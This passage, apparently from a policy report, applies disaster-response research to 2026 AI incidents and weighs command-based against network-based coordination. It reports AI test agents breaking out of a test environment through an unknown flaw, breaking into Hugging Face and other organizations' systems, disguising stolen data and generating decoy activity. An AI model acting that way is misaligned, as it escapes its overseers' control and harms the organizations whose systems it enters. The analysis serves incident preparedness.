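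None of these parties could recall the private copies or make people forget that the ability exists. A safer version would help honest developers, who would probably switch to it, but an attacker would keep the old one. Only fixing the control system would protect the utilities from an attacker with a copy, and ordinary coordinated disclosure works for that. The researcher should therefore contact both the model's maker and the control system's manufacturer, whose customers may take months to update.

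Updating software can't counter some dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a poison. Governments could ask suppliers to watch for suspicious orders of ingredients and could prepare hospitals, but these measures are slower and less reliable than a software update.

### No responder, or many?

Critics of open weights can argue from this that releasing a model's weights gives up the best response to an incident. Switching a model off is the quickest way to limit its harm, but nobody can do that once the weights are open. Defending every possible target is slower and less reliable. Against a worm like the University of Toronto researchers', for example, responders would have to clean up one device at a time.

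Being able to shut down a closed model helps only if the developer notices the problem and decides to act. In June, OpenAI's staff saw agents misbehaving and let the test continue. Closed weights can also be stolen and, like open weights, can't then be recalled. These limits on the first premise weaken the argument but don't defeat it. In July, OpenAI shut down a whole family of models within days, which no one could have done with an open model.

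Defenders of openness argue that it allows more people to respond to an incident. Anyone can test an open model without asking permission, whereas METR had to negotiate over which records it could see. Users can also turn to an open model when commercial models block their requests, as Hugging Face's investigators did. PHP is the best example of openness helping a response, since Calif, OpenAI, Wiz and Trail of Bits could all examine its code, and nearly 100 vendors helped distribute the fix.

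The PHP flaws went unfound for a decade even though the code was open, and the Log4j feature behind Log4Shell had been public since 2013. Anyone could have looked, but people mostly didn't until someone paid for an audit or a model made looking easier. Weights are also much harder to read than code. A researcher can run tests on a model but can't tell from reading its weights that it is able to attack a water utility. Once a problem is found, someone still has to write the repair. PHP had a team to do that, but no such repair exists for most abilities of an open-weight model.

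The disagreement is therefore largely about where people can block the harm. If they can block it at the target, as with a flaw in a control system, openness probably helps, because many more people can find the weakness and prepare defenses. If the only effective measure is to withdraw the model, openness removes that option, and additional responders can do little but warn people. Before releasing weights, a developer would need to know which kind of ability the model has, including abilities that someone could add later with cheap training, because after release no single party can change the outcome.

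## Improvisation and speed

Few responders to the incidents of 2026 had a plan that fitted. PHP's maintainers could at least follow the customs of coordinated disclosure, but Hugging Face's staff had to find a new tool during their investigation, and the volunteers on the German wiki had no guidance for dealing with a swarm of agents. Disaster researchers call this improvisation, which is action that people work out during an event because no plan, tool or role fits. Kendra and Wachtendorf, in an essay on Hurricane Katrina for the US Social Science Research Council, describe it as reworking knowledge in new ways under tight time limits.

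Emergency managers used to see improvisation as evidence that somebody had failed to plan. *Improvisation, Creativity, and the Art of Emergency Management* (Kendra and Wachtendorf, 2006) treats it instead as a separate ability that people need even when they have planned well. *Institutional and emergent improvisation in response to disasters in Slovenia* (Malešič, 2021) notes that improvisation is neither good nor bad in itself and can become part of the problem.

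Improvisation is different from flexibility, which means choosing among the options in a plan. Before the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010, BP planned to respond to an oil spill by collecting the oil at the surface with skimmers. Sending more skimmers, or sending them somewhere else, would have been flexible. But a well had failed far below the surface, and engineers had to devise a way to cap it. *Planning and Improvisation in Emergency Management*, by McEntire, Boudrot and colleagues, uses this as an example of improvisation. Capping the well took nearly three months, so improvisation isn't always quick.

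Quarantelli describes panic as fleeing wildly, running around aimlessly or breaking down in hysterics, and reports that research has found it extremely rare in disasters. It requires a sudden threat to one's own life in a confined space, a way out that still seems open, and nobody nearby who can help. Hardly any AI incident puts responders in that position. Officials who took their websites offline over the PHP flaws may have been frightened, and may even have been wrong, but they weren't panicking, because they were weighing one risk against another.

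### Three kinds of improvisation

Kendra and Wachtendorf arrived in New York two days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and stayed for two months, according to the University of Delaware's *ON 9/11, AMERICA'S DUNKIRK*. Wachtendorf wrote her dissertation on what they found. The two sort improvisation by what it does to the existing response:

- Reproductive improvisation replaces something that the event has destroyed or disrupted.
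- Adaptive improvisation reshapes something that still exists but no longer suits the need.
- Creative improvisation adds something that the response never had.

The replacement of New York's emergency operations center is a clear case of reproductive improvisation. The center was in 7 World Trade Center, which burned and collapsed on September 11, 2001, and the city had no backup site. Officials set up a substitute in the library of the Police Academy and later moved to a pier on the Hudson River. They had no plan for losing the center, but earlier planning and exercises had taught them what it was for. The agencies also knew one another, partly from preparing for the year-2000 computer bug. By luck, the city had already scheduled a bioterrorism drill at the pier for September 12.

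The boat evacuation of Lower Manhattan was creative, because the harbor had no plan for a mass evacuation. With roads, bridges and tunnels closed, people who fled south were stuck at the water. Ferries, tugs, dinner cruise boats and other private vessels began to pick them up. Mulvaney writes for History.com that the Coast Guard called for "all available boats" at 10:45 a.m., nearly two hours after boats had started work. He puts the total at about 800 mariners on at least 150 vessels.

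The usual estimate is that they moved half a million people in nine hours, or about 55,000 an hour. Spilman, reviewing Kendra and Wachtendorf's book on the evacuation, gives 300,000 to 500,000 in around ten hours. *COMMUNITY BEHAVIOR AND RESPONSE TO DISASTER* (2010), a book chapter, puts the number as high as a million. The estimates presumably vary so much because nobody was counting passengers. Nobody had planned the operation either, so even the lowest figure is remarkable.

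On their return trips, the boats carried equipment, supplies and rescue workers to Manhattan. This was adaptive improvisation, since it gave an existing operation a second use. The Coast Guard joined an effort that others had started. In a radio call quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, it told anyone who wanted to help to report to Governors Island. Malešič calls this kind of cooperation between official and self-organized responders "combined improvisation".

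The boundaries between the three kinds depend on point of view. The evacuation was new for the harbor as a whole, but for a ferry captain it was closer to an ordinary crossing with far too many passengers.

### How individuals change their roles

Gary Webb looked at individual responders in the Disaster Research Center's archives, which cover natural disasters, technological crises and civil disturbances. Webb (2004), in *Role improvising during crisis situations*, identifies five things that people change about their roles. All five are easy to recognize in other cases:

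- **Procedures.** Dispatchers stop keeping formal records when too many calls come in, one of the patterns that Dynes and Quarantelli list.
- **Status.** A deputy starts giving orders because nobody can reach the chief.
- **Normative order.** A hospital stops checking whether patients can pay.
- **Equipment.** The crew of a dinner cruise boat uses it to evacuate office workers.
- **Location.** A funeral director with no morgue of his own runs one at the YMCA.

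Many of these changes save time because people skip a step. Dynes and Quarantelli propose that in a crisis, organizations make more decisions and make them faster, mostly at lower levels. Members consult each other less, and superiors often approve a decision only after someone has acted on it. The drawback is that different parts of the organization lose track of what the others are doing.

Too little improvisation can also do harm. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, truck drivers delivering ice reportedly called their head office for instructions when they arrived instead of unloading. Kendra and Wachtendorf relied on early news accounts for this, so the details may be wrong. They argue that people on the scene improvise better when they can make decisions themselves and their employers tolerate honest mistakes. Webb and Chevreau (2006), in *Planning to improvise*, criticize planners for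 still preferring centralized schemes that discourage improvisation, even though researchers have documented its importance for decades.

### Mann Gulch, 1949

An improvised solution may save only its inventor if nobody else adopts it. This happened in a Montana forest fire that killed 13 men on August 5, 1949. *The Collapse of Sensemaking in Organizations* (Weick, 1993) analyzes the fire using Norman Maclean's book *Young Men and Fire*.

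Fifteen smokejumpers, firefighters who parachute into remote areas, landed near a small fire in Mann Gulch. Their radio was smashed because its parachute failed to open. A ranger who had been fighting the fire alone joined them. At around 5:40 p.m. the foreman, Wagner Dodge, saw that the fire had crossed the gulch 200 yards ahead and was coming toward them. He turned the crew around and led them up a steep slope through tall grass. The flames were 30 feet high and moved at 610 feet a minute (about seven miles an hour), faster than the men could climb.

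Dodge yelled at the men to drop their tools. Then he set fire to the grass ahead and told everyone to lie on the burned patch, where the main fire would have no fuel. None of the other 15 did. Dodge lay down in the ashes and survived, and two men got through a crevice in the ridge unburned. The others died in the fire or of their burns. The official time of the disaster is 5:56, but some evidence suggests it came sooner.

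Dodge's idea had some precedent in the Forest Service's four guidelines for such emergencies, which included starting a backfire and choosing the spot where the fire hits you. Weick argues that the escape fire fits all four if they are read loosely, and that long experience allowed Dodge to combine them in a new way. His crew had less experience, hardly knew him, and had talked little all afternoon. Weick thinks the order to drop their tools also undid the roles that had made them a crew. People under pressure fall back on their most practiced response, which for these men was running.

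The crew responded reasonably, even though the conditions that Quarantelli lists for panic were present. Getting to the top of a ridge was another of the four guidelines. It saved two men, but it was too slow a response to this fire.

Weick's explanation goes further than the evidence supports. Maclean began gathering documents about 27 years after the fire, when Dodge was long dead and only two other witnesses were left. Some of the men may not have heard the order. Still, Dodge seems to have had a much harder job than the boat captains in New York. A captain who saw another boat loading passengers immediately understood what it was doing and could do the same. Dodge was asking his men to walk into a fire, with no time to explain why.

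Firefighters later adopted the escape fire, one man's improvisation, as a standard tactic. Improvisations rarely become standard practice. In a study of a fire service, Macpherson and colleagues found that crews kept their improvisations hidden, that local managers who noticed them tried to deal with them locally, and that most led to no wider learning.

### Hugging Face's change of model

Hugging Face had to improvise in July 2026 because it could not analyze the attack log with its first choice of tool, leading commercial models accessed through the providers' online services. The analysis involved submitting large amounts of real attack material, which the providers' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

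The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. AI agents using this model reconstructed the timeline, worked out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoy activity. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

This was mainly reproductive improvisation. The staff replaced a tool they could no longer use, much as New York's officials restored their operations center. In Webb's terms, they changed both equipment and location. The new location also had the advantage of keeping the attack data, and the credentials it referenced, within the company's systems.

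If Hugging Face had already approved GLM-5.2 as a backup, switching to it would have been flexibility within a plan. The company now advises other defenders to vet in advance a capable model they can run themselves.

The switch depended on several things that nobody had arranged for that purpose. Z.ai had released a capable model that anyone could download. Hugging Face had the computing power to run it and works with other people's models every day. The staff also had a detailed log to analyze and needed no outside permission. A hospital or a town council would have few of these advantages. In the comments on the company's announcement, one reader asked whether a smaller model would be good enough for victims without expensive hardware. Another replied that four desktop AI computers could run GLM-5.2. If so, many companies could afford the machines, but they would still need someone who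 knew how to use them for this kind of analysis.

The claim of hours instead of days is the company's own estimate, and nobody did the same analysis by hand for comparison. The first results were also incomplete. 凤凰网科技's *揭秘AI入侵Hugging Face全过程* (2026), a Chinese news report based on TechCrunch's coverage, reports that the initial automated analysis found only a small part of the leaked data. Researchers then worked out how the agents had disguised the rest, and the true amount was about four times as large.

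AI greatly shortened the first reading of the evidence, but getting the account right still took weeks. The company published its full reconstruction on July 27, two weeks after the agents' last action. It covers about 17,600 actions in roughly 6,280 clusters, according to the extract skybrian posted in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The company later corrected the length of the campaign, its description of the datasets and, on July 30, its statements about third parties, according to Dubach in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

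### The argument from speed

Even a good improvised response may be too slow for AI agents. The argument is that self-organized responders take days to get started, while agents can go from a first foothold to administrator access in under 13 hours, as Willison says they did in July.

Self-organized responses to AI incidents have usually taken days or longer, mainly because people didn't know there was anything to respond to. Such responses can start much faster when the problem is visible. The first New York boats set out almost as soon as the first plane hit, when everyone in the harbor could see that something was wrong. Quarantelli found that when organizations are slow to mobilize after a disaster, it is mostly because they don't yet know what has happened and what people need. The public could not have known about the intrusion until Hugging Face announced it on July 16. Dynes and Quarantelli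 add that people who lack information but expect it soon tend to hesitate. OpenAI may have hesitated for this reason before it told the Australian agencies about the Medicare breach.

The 13-hour figure is well documented, but it comes from a single intrusion. The agents were running without their usual safeguards and found several weaknesses they could combine. The intrusion might have taken longer against a better-defended company, or less time with a more capable model. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed, but this isn't very reassuring because Hugging Face stresses that AI agents can test far more routes than a human attacker and replace failed ones faster. AI agents also leave defenders with more evidence to interpret.

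Even if both claims are true, self-organized responders are not too late if useful work remains after an agent gets administrator access, and in July a lot remained. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems, and the test they came from was still running at OpenAI six days after Hugging Face had cut them off. People with accounts on other services needed a warning. METR had also yet to investigate how the agents had cooperated, which InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) covers.

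Some incidents also develop slowly. Agents posted on the German wiki for about four weeks, and OpenAI's technical report traces related behavior on the company's own systems back to May. A group that needed five days to organize could still have responded to the wiki posts within the first week if anyone had recognized what they were.

Responders can also use AI. With it, Hugging Face's analysis and Wiedermann-Moeller's search for other affected sites both went much faster than people could have managed by reading. But AI does less to shorten the time people spend waiting for someone with authority or trying to convince a stranger that a warning is real. For example, a faster analysis of the Medicare breach would not have made Services Australia read OpenAI's email any sooner.

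The argument from speed is strongest when the harm is quick and irreversible. In July, the agents only simulated the commands that could have deleted or changed Hugging Face's cloud resources, according to 凤凰网科技. This left responders with working systems to investigate and rebuild. If agents had wiped those systems, transferred money or moved machinery, they could have done most of the damage in the first few hours. Responders who arrived on the third day could not have reversed it, though they could still have warned other possible victims.

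| Part of the response | Time in the 2026 cases | Does speed rule out self-organized responders? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping agents from gaining control | Under 13 hours at Hugging Face | Yes |
| Cutting them off from the victim's systems | Up to 2.4 days at Hugging Face | Often, and they usually lack access anyway |
| Finding out whose agents they are | 9 days at Hugging Face, about three months for the German wiki | No |
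| Warning other victims | Days to months | No, if they can find out who the victims are |
| Establishing the causes and the full damage | Weeks to months | No |

Most official responders are also too slow to help at the start of an incident. Neither the FBI nor California's emergency office could have stopped the agents at Hugging Face within 13 hours, and the company's own security team took longer than that. Acting in time would have required an automatic shutdown, or staff on duty with the authority to disconnect systems immediately. But automatic controls react only to what their designers thought to look for, and the agents got out of OpenAI's test environment through a flaw that nobody there knew about. When a control misses something like that, people have to improvise, even if they start late.

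## Coordination by command and by network

People who improvise separately can get in one another's way. A site owner may delete posts that a researcher needs as evidence, and a company may publish a flaw before anyone has a fix. Coordination means fitting their work together so that each party helps the others, or at least doesn't undo their work. In a 1994 survey, Thomas Malone and Kevin Crowston define it as managing the dependencies between activities.

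It is easy to confuse with three other things:

- Communication is passing on information. OpenAI communicated with Hugging Face on July 17, when it asked about its own data, but the two companies went on investigating separately.
- Cooperation is working willingly toward a shared goal. The volunteers who searched for stray agents were cooperative, yet they produced overlapping lists of sites.
- Command is the right to give orders that others must follow. It is one way to coordinate, but close to 100 vendors mostly coordinated the PHP repair without a common boss.

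Quarantelli observed that everyone in a disaster favors coordination, but by "coordination" some officials mean that organizations should tell each other their plans, while others mean that one agency should make the decisions.

### How the Incident Command System works

The best-known scheme for coordinating by command is the Incident Command System (ICS), which runs an emergency under one chain of command with preset functions. The US Forest Service and California's fire agencies developed it in the decade after the fall of 1970, when wildfires in Southern California killed 16 people in 13 days. Fire departments had arrived at those fires with incompatible radios, different words for the same equipment and no agreement about who was in charge. A presidential order in 2003 led to the system's adoption across the country, and federal preparedness grants came to require its use.

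An incident under ICS develops roughly like this:

1. The first qualified responder to arrive takes command, whatever their rank, and is responsible for every function until someone else takes it over.
2. As the incident grows, the commander fills only the functions it needs. Operations does the work on the ground, planning tracks the situation and prepares for what comes next, logistics finds people and supplies, and finance records the costs. Separate officers handle safety, public information and liaison with outside organizations.
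3. Everyone reports to one supervisor, and each supervisor has three to seven subordinates. With five each, three layers below the commander hold 155 people.
4. For each shift, often 12 or 24 hours, the commander sets objectives and the planning staff turn them into a written action plan.
5. If several agencies have legal responsibility, their leaders form a unified command. They agree on one set of objectives, and each agency keeps authority over its own staff.
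6. A more qualified commander can take over after a briefing. The structure shrinks again as units go home.

Technology companies have borrowed much of this. Google, for example, based its procedure for handling service failures on ICS. A company can do so easily because it can already tell its staff what to do.

### Dynes's two models

Dynes and colleagues were already complaining in 1972 that much of the theory of emergency planning came from military personnel working on military problems, and that former officers brought an emphasis on "control" to civilian planning. They wanted planners to fit plans to how people usually behave instead of expecting people to conform. They also thought it more important to respond appropriately than quickly, because acting on bad information can create as many problems as the disaster itself.

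Dynes turned the complaint into a contrast between two models in a 1994 article, *Community Emergency Planning*. The military model assumes that a disaster produces chaos, which officials must end through command and control. On this view, ordinary people are helpless or a nuisance, and the existing organizations of a town can't be relied on. Dynes argued that field research contradicted this picture, and offered a problem-solving model built on three other ideas:

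- **Continuity.** People and organizations keep most of their habits, skills and relationships in a disaster, so planners should build on them.
- **Coordination.** The main difficulty is matching scattered resources to needs, and a stronger central authority doesn't necessarily help with that.
- **Cooperation.** Most people want to help, so planners should make it easy for them to do so.

Defenders of ICS can fairly say that this is a caricature of their system. The six steps don't assume that civilians panic, and unified command lets agencies keep their independence. Dynes is also vague about what should happen when cooperative people want incompatible things. Chainguard and the PHP Foundation, for example, both wanted users to be safe, but goodwill couldn't settle their disagreement about when to publish the repair.

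His criticism is more convincing about what a chain of command leaves out. The German wiki's moderator, the volunteers and the Reuters journalists shared no supervisor and had no reason to accept one, so a plan that begins by placing every responder under a commander would have had no role for them.

### Evidence on command systems

In *The Incident Command System* (2001), Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts found that a large fire department was more flexible than its hierarchy suggests. Commanders added or removed parts of the structure as a fire changed. Firefighters switched roles, and authority over a decision could pass to whoever had the relevant expertise, even if that person was junior. If an approach failed, the crew could pull back and start again with a different structure.

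The department also tolerated improvisation within limits, and its officers worked to maintain a shared understanding of the fire. This flexibility depended on people who had trained together and used the same terms. The smokejumpers at Mann Gulch hardly knew their foreman, and they didn't follow him into the ashes of his escape fire.

In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Dick Buck, Joseph Trainor and Benigno Aguirre examined how federal urban search and rescue teams, which dig people out of collapsed buildings, used ICS in nine disasters. It worked best when the responders already belonged to a community, the work was routine for them, and few new groups or goals emerged during the event. It worked less well when responders didn't know one another, volunteers played a large part, or organizations disagreed about what to do. The researchers doubted that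 ICS could be the organizing principle for every kind of disaster. Specialist rescue teams see only part of a response, but the same conditions plausibly matter for many other responders.

Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) helps reconcile the two studies. He treats ICS as a hierarchy placed on top of a network of organizations that didn't choose to work together. In the American crises he compared, including Hurricane Katrina, the commander's formal authority was never enough. Commanders also relied on trust built earlier and often had to share authority. Adding organizations brought useful resources but made the network harder to manage.

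The conditions for command look much worse in the AI cases than in a wildfire:

| Condition | Wildfire | PHP2Shell | Hugging Face intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responders know one another | Usually | Partly; the PHP team had no contacts at some large hosts | OpenAI and Hugging Face were in touch, but not as responders |
| The work is familiar | Yes | Yes | For the victim's security team, less so for the developer |
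| They agree on the goal | Mostly | On the repair, but not on its timing | On stopping the agents, less on how to describe the event |
| Someone has authority over all of them | Often, by law or prior agreement | No | No |

A more basic obstacle is that ICS organizes responders who know they are at the same incident, and OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't know that until July 20. A unified command would have helped them plan the cleanup, but somebody first had to discover who belonged in it.

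### The Conficker Working Group

A network formed to deal with this kind of problem in 2008, when a worm called Conficker began spreading through Windows computers. The worm linked infected machines into a botnet, a set of computers that someone else can control remotely. The fullest account is The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study that the US Department of Homeland Security commissioned.

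Microsoft had released a fix for the flaw the worm exploited on October 23, 2008, outside its usual monthly schedule. That was the last day of a meeting of botnet specialists near Washington, who agreed to watch for attacks. The worm appeared on November 21. One security firm estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the fix in January, and people with counterfeit copies of Windows had no access to it.

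Each infected computer generated a list of 250 domain names a day and tried to contact them for instructions. The worm's author could work out the list in advance, register one name, and use it to send new code to the infected computers. Defenders could work out the same list, so they tried to register or block every name first. They needed help from registries, the organizations that run domain endings such as .com or .de.

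Nobody had the authority to assemble all the necessary parties, so they organized themselves. Microsoft, antivirus companies, academic researchers and registry operators joined, along with ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the domain name system. The group had no official sponsor. It was an emergent group in the disaster researchers' sense, although most of its members came from established organizations. CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and Industry Response* (2009), which reprints Microsoft's case study, praises the amount of collaboration among vendors that normally compete.

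The author adapted by releasing a new version, Conficker C, which appeared in February 2009 and reached nearly a million machines that already had an older one. From April 1 it would generate 50,000 domain names a day, 200 times as many as before, under more than 100 top-level domains. The group had less than three weeks to organize cooperation across more than 100 countries. ICANN could not simply order national registries to take part, but enough of them did that the group blocked most of the names.

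Members considered this their greatest success because they believed they had kept Conficker's author from taking control of the botnet. They probably overestimated that success. According to ICANN's *Conficker Summary and Review*, a set of slides from June 2009, the C version also let infected machines pass code directly to one another, which no registry could block. According to the slides, another version appeared on already infected machines on April 1, so somebody could still deliver code to part of the botnet. The Rendon Group's report also relied on interviews with 15 members, who reviewed the draft. The intentions of Conficker's author remained unclear, so it is hard to know how much damage the group prevented.

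Members were more critical of the cleanup. Millions of computers stayed infected, and some interviewees doubted that cleaning all of them had ever been realistic. Only a computer's owner can clean it, perhaps with help from an internet provider, whereas a registry can block a domain name for everyone at once.

Governments joined the response late. The Department of Homeland Security released a detection tool on March 30, 2009, more than four months after the worm appeared and two days before the April 1 deadline. The group had relied on personal contacts to alert US officials, which was neither sufficient nor prudent according to the study's recommendations. The recommended alternative is an official route for warnings, with information moving in both directions.

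The other recommendations are partly meant to make the network less dependent on its volunteers. They include hiring two or three people to keep track of tasks, rotating duties to prevent exhaustion, storing shared data with a neutral party, and agreeing early on who may use or publish it. The advice on leadership is less consistent, combining a leadership team that has a formal way of making decisions with consensus without hierarchy. The members evidently wanted someone to settle disputes but didn't want a boss, which is understandable in a group of competitors who could leave at any time.

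### The case for a lead agency

Some of the same frustrations lead people to propose that a government agency should run the response to a serious AI incident. The case rests on four premises:

1. The parties' actions depend on one another, so someone has to decide what happens in what order.
2. When the parties disagree, a body with authority can settle the matter faster than they can by negotiating.
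3. Neither the developer nor the victim should be that body, because the developer has an interest in the outcome and the victim can't inspect the model.
4. A government agency named in advance would have the information, expertise and reach to decide well.

The claim about dependence is sound. OpenAI's cleanup, for example, could have destroyed evidence that both investigations needed.

Authority would also have helped in the dispute over the PHP repair, but most of the delay in the 2026 cases came from people not knowing about one another rather than from disagreement. Hugging Face had reported its intrusion to law enforcement by July 16. If the same office had also received a report that OpenAI's agents had taken over a server on July 5, somebody there might have asked OpenAI about Hugging Face four days before the companies made the connection. The office would not have needed the power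 to give orders to do this.

The developer isn't neutral, which is a good reason not to let it decide everything, but government agencies can also have a stake in an incident. The UK's AI Security Institute was running the test in which Claude attacked real organizations, and an Australian agency was the victim in the Medicare breach. An agency in either position would have to let someone else lead the response.

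The premise about information and expertise is the weakest. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Rebecca Hersman (2026), a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes the June dispute over Anthropic's models as a "pickup game". She recounts that the government and the company had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went. The government ordered the models offline on June 12 and could get that done within hours, but the two sides took 18 days to settle whether the models should stay offline. Anthropic restored access on June 30, after they reached an agreement.

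In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) at Chatham House, a London think tank, propose giving the government institutes that test AI a formal, funded role in a crisis. Governments would define beforehand which events activate emergency powers, and those powers would have democratic oversight. The researchers also want technical tools ready in advance, such as procedures for shutting down a model or distributing a repair.

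This would bring expertise and authority closer together than they were in June. It could also make the institutes' ordinary work harder, because developers that now give an institute early access to their models may be less open with a body that can order those models shut down. The institute could keep its testers separate from the officials who issue orders, but then the officials would again depend on someone else's expertise.

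### The case for a prearranged network

Advocates of a network point out that access to the relevant systems is spread among companies, researchers and governments in different countries, and no agency can command them all. A US agency could order OpenAI to stop a test, but it couldn't order the host of an Austrian wiki to preserve its logs or a Chinese company to withdraw a model. If most of the response has to be voluntary, it will go faster when the parties have already agreed how to work together.

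Such agreements don't need a common superior. During the 2013 siege of the Westgate mall in Nairobi, people on Twitter used several competing hashtags until responders agreed on one. In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) recalls this case and a later effort he helped with, in which experts used structured consensus to work out how two countries would coordinate social media in a shared disaster. A hashtag is a much smaller matter than access to a company's logs, but independent responders can save a lot of time by agreeing on a label, an order of steps or a place to put information.

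Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion center, where government and industry would pool what they know. "Fusion center" is the American term for an office that combines information from several agencies. The government has classified intelligence about what hostile states and other groups are trying to do, and developers know what their models can do, so neither can judge the danger of misuse well alone. Hersman thinks the next crisis may involve biology, where the two sides have fewer established ways to share information than in cybersecurity. Three other Washington think tanks have made related proposals, including one for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

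The center would address deliberate misuse, mostly before an attack. It would need a wider membership to handle a control incident. Hugging Face, Services Australia and the operator of the German wiki all had evidence that a developer needed, but none would be an obvious member of a group for intelligence agencies and frontier developers. A center could take their reports without admitting them to classified meetings, but they would need to know that it existed.

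Any network gets harder to coordinate as it grows. One hundred members form 4,950 possible pairs, so they can't all keep in touch directly. If one member acts as a hub, as the PHP team did, 99 links are enough. But each new member could also leak information, and the Rendon Group noted that cyber threats were growing faster than the number of vetted experts able to fight them.

The most serious objection is that a network can't make anyone take part. A developer that wants to conceal an incident can stay silent, and a member that breaks an agreement may suffer nothing worse than exclusion from the next one. The threat of exclusion works on Chainguard, which needs early access to repairs, but it would work less well on a large developer that has more information than the rest of the network combined.

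The choice between command and network should therefore depend on which decisions need authority. Matching evidence, distributing a repair and warning potential victims mostly require information and trust, so a network suits them. Stopping a test over a company's objection, or forcing the company to preserve and disclose records, requires legal power. Companies can use a command structure internally when staff have to shut systems down. This would resemble the arrangement Moynihan describes, in which command operates within a network.

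### Brokers

Networks often depend on a few people or organizations, which sociologists call brokers, to connect parties who would otherwise have no contact. In an AI incident, a good broker would know whom to call at a developer, understand the victim's evidence, and have enough credibility with both the developer and the victim that each would answer.

In 2026 Reuters acted as a broker for the volunteers tracing stray agents, and METR did so between OpenAI and the public. Brokering was not either organization's job, and Reuters also had its story to protect, while METR had its future access. A broker can also become a bottleneck, because people who rely on one person to reach the other side may be unable to do so when that person is asleep, changes jobs or falls out with somebody.

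Formally assigning a person or organization to connect responders helps with some of this. ICS has a liaison officer for outside organizations. After the Morris worm disrupted the early internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency funded a coordination center at Carnegie Mellon University, later known as CERT/CC, to connect people who found security problems with those who could fix them. The center had no power to order a repair. People reported problems to it because its staff knew whom to contact, and companies answered because they expected its reports to be worth reading.

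An AI counterpart could take a victim's evidence and check it privately with several developers, without publishing server names or accusing anyone. Its staff would need to be able to read both security logs and records of model behavior, and they could not work for any developer they might have to question.

### When to involve other countries

Brokers and agencies also need to know when an incident concerns another government. Gomez and Machado propose eight checks, applied in order:

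1. Did AI help cause the incident?
2. Does it fall within scope, which excludes military uses, for example?
3. Did it involve help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of a model's weights, or loss of the developer's control? If so, escalate immediately, before anyone has confirmed harm.
4. Should officials assess it alone or with related incidents?
5. How severe is the harm, on a five-level scale?
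6. If the harm alone is not severe enough, does containing it require cooperation across borders?
7. Is any harm irreversible, with consequences in other countries?
8. If there was no harm, did a near-miss reveal a poorly controlled risk that other countries or developers share?

The early triggers matter most because a developer may notice the danger long before any damage occurs. Under this scheme, OpenAI's discovery of the Medicare breach should have led to a prompt international alert, because its agent had acted outside the company's control and entered another government's server.

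"Loss of developer control" needs a narrower definition than its ordinary meaning. An agent that files a form its operator didn't want filed is out of control in some sense, but if every such case triggered an alert, governments would soon stop reading the alerts. To address the general problem, Gomez and Machado recommend walking through real incidents beforehand to see which thresholds people can apply under time pressure.

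Grouping related incidents is also difficult because no developer can see every other developer's incidents. Some of the influence campaigns examined left no signal in any developer's systems, and only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them. An international arrangement that relies only on developers' reports would miss such campaigns.

### The US–China incident line

The United States and China, which have the leading AI companies, have agreed to set up a direct channel for AI incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York on September 20, 2026, and kept the dispute over chip exports out of it (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Both governments announced the agreement after a summit in Washington later that week. They also planned a separate agreement on crisis communication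 between their militaries (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026).

The public commitment is one sentence long. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both versions, which are nearly identical except that the White House writes "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council writes "AI incidents". In a speech on November 10, Bessent added that either government should be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

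A week later, neither side had publicly explained who would staff the channel, which incidents qualified, or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A broader dialogue on AI was also due in November, but Gilad Abiri's November 24 Caixin column on what the two countries should discuss next, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), still described it as forthcoming. The line is therefore best regarded as an agreement to build a channel.

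A communication line needs staff to read incoming messages. OpenAI's warning to Australia sat unread for more than a day. Even a staffed line works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister declined a call from the US defense secretary. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before they face an emergency. Routine messages about minor incidents would help create that habit and show each side whether the other replies.

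An alert must also be believable. Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, as cited by EconoTimes, that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one country could mistake a technical event for an attack. If an American company's test agents broke into a Chinese power company, the US government could call to say that nobody had ordered it, but a government that had ordered it would say the same. Details that the victim can check, such as the accounts the agents used and the time they stopped, would be more persuasive. Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their investigations with this kind of evidence, but two rival governments would have to share it without revealing how they monitor their own networks. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, suggests starting with limited technical information that isn't sensitive.

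A hotline between capitals can't pass on a warning that the sending government doesn't have. It would not have sped up the notice of the Medicare breach unless OpenAI had told Washington first, and in November the White House was still working out how developers should do so. It is also unclear which government would consider an open-weight model its own if, for example, a Chinese model running on an American company's servers attacked a third country.

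The international system for nuclear accidents is more specific. A few months after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to report an accident whose radioactive release could affect another country's safety. It lists what to report, including the time, place and likely cause. Wilkinson and colleagues cite Chernobyl as a case where agreement became possible only after a disaster, and recommend drafting similar treaties for AI now so that governments can adopt them quickly after a crisis. The September agreement suggests that two rivals can take a small step before a crisis, though they have yet to settle the details that would make the agreement useful.

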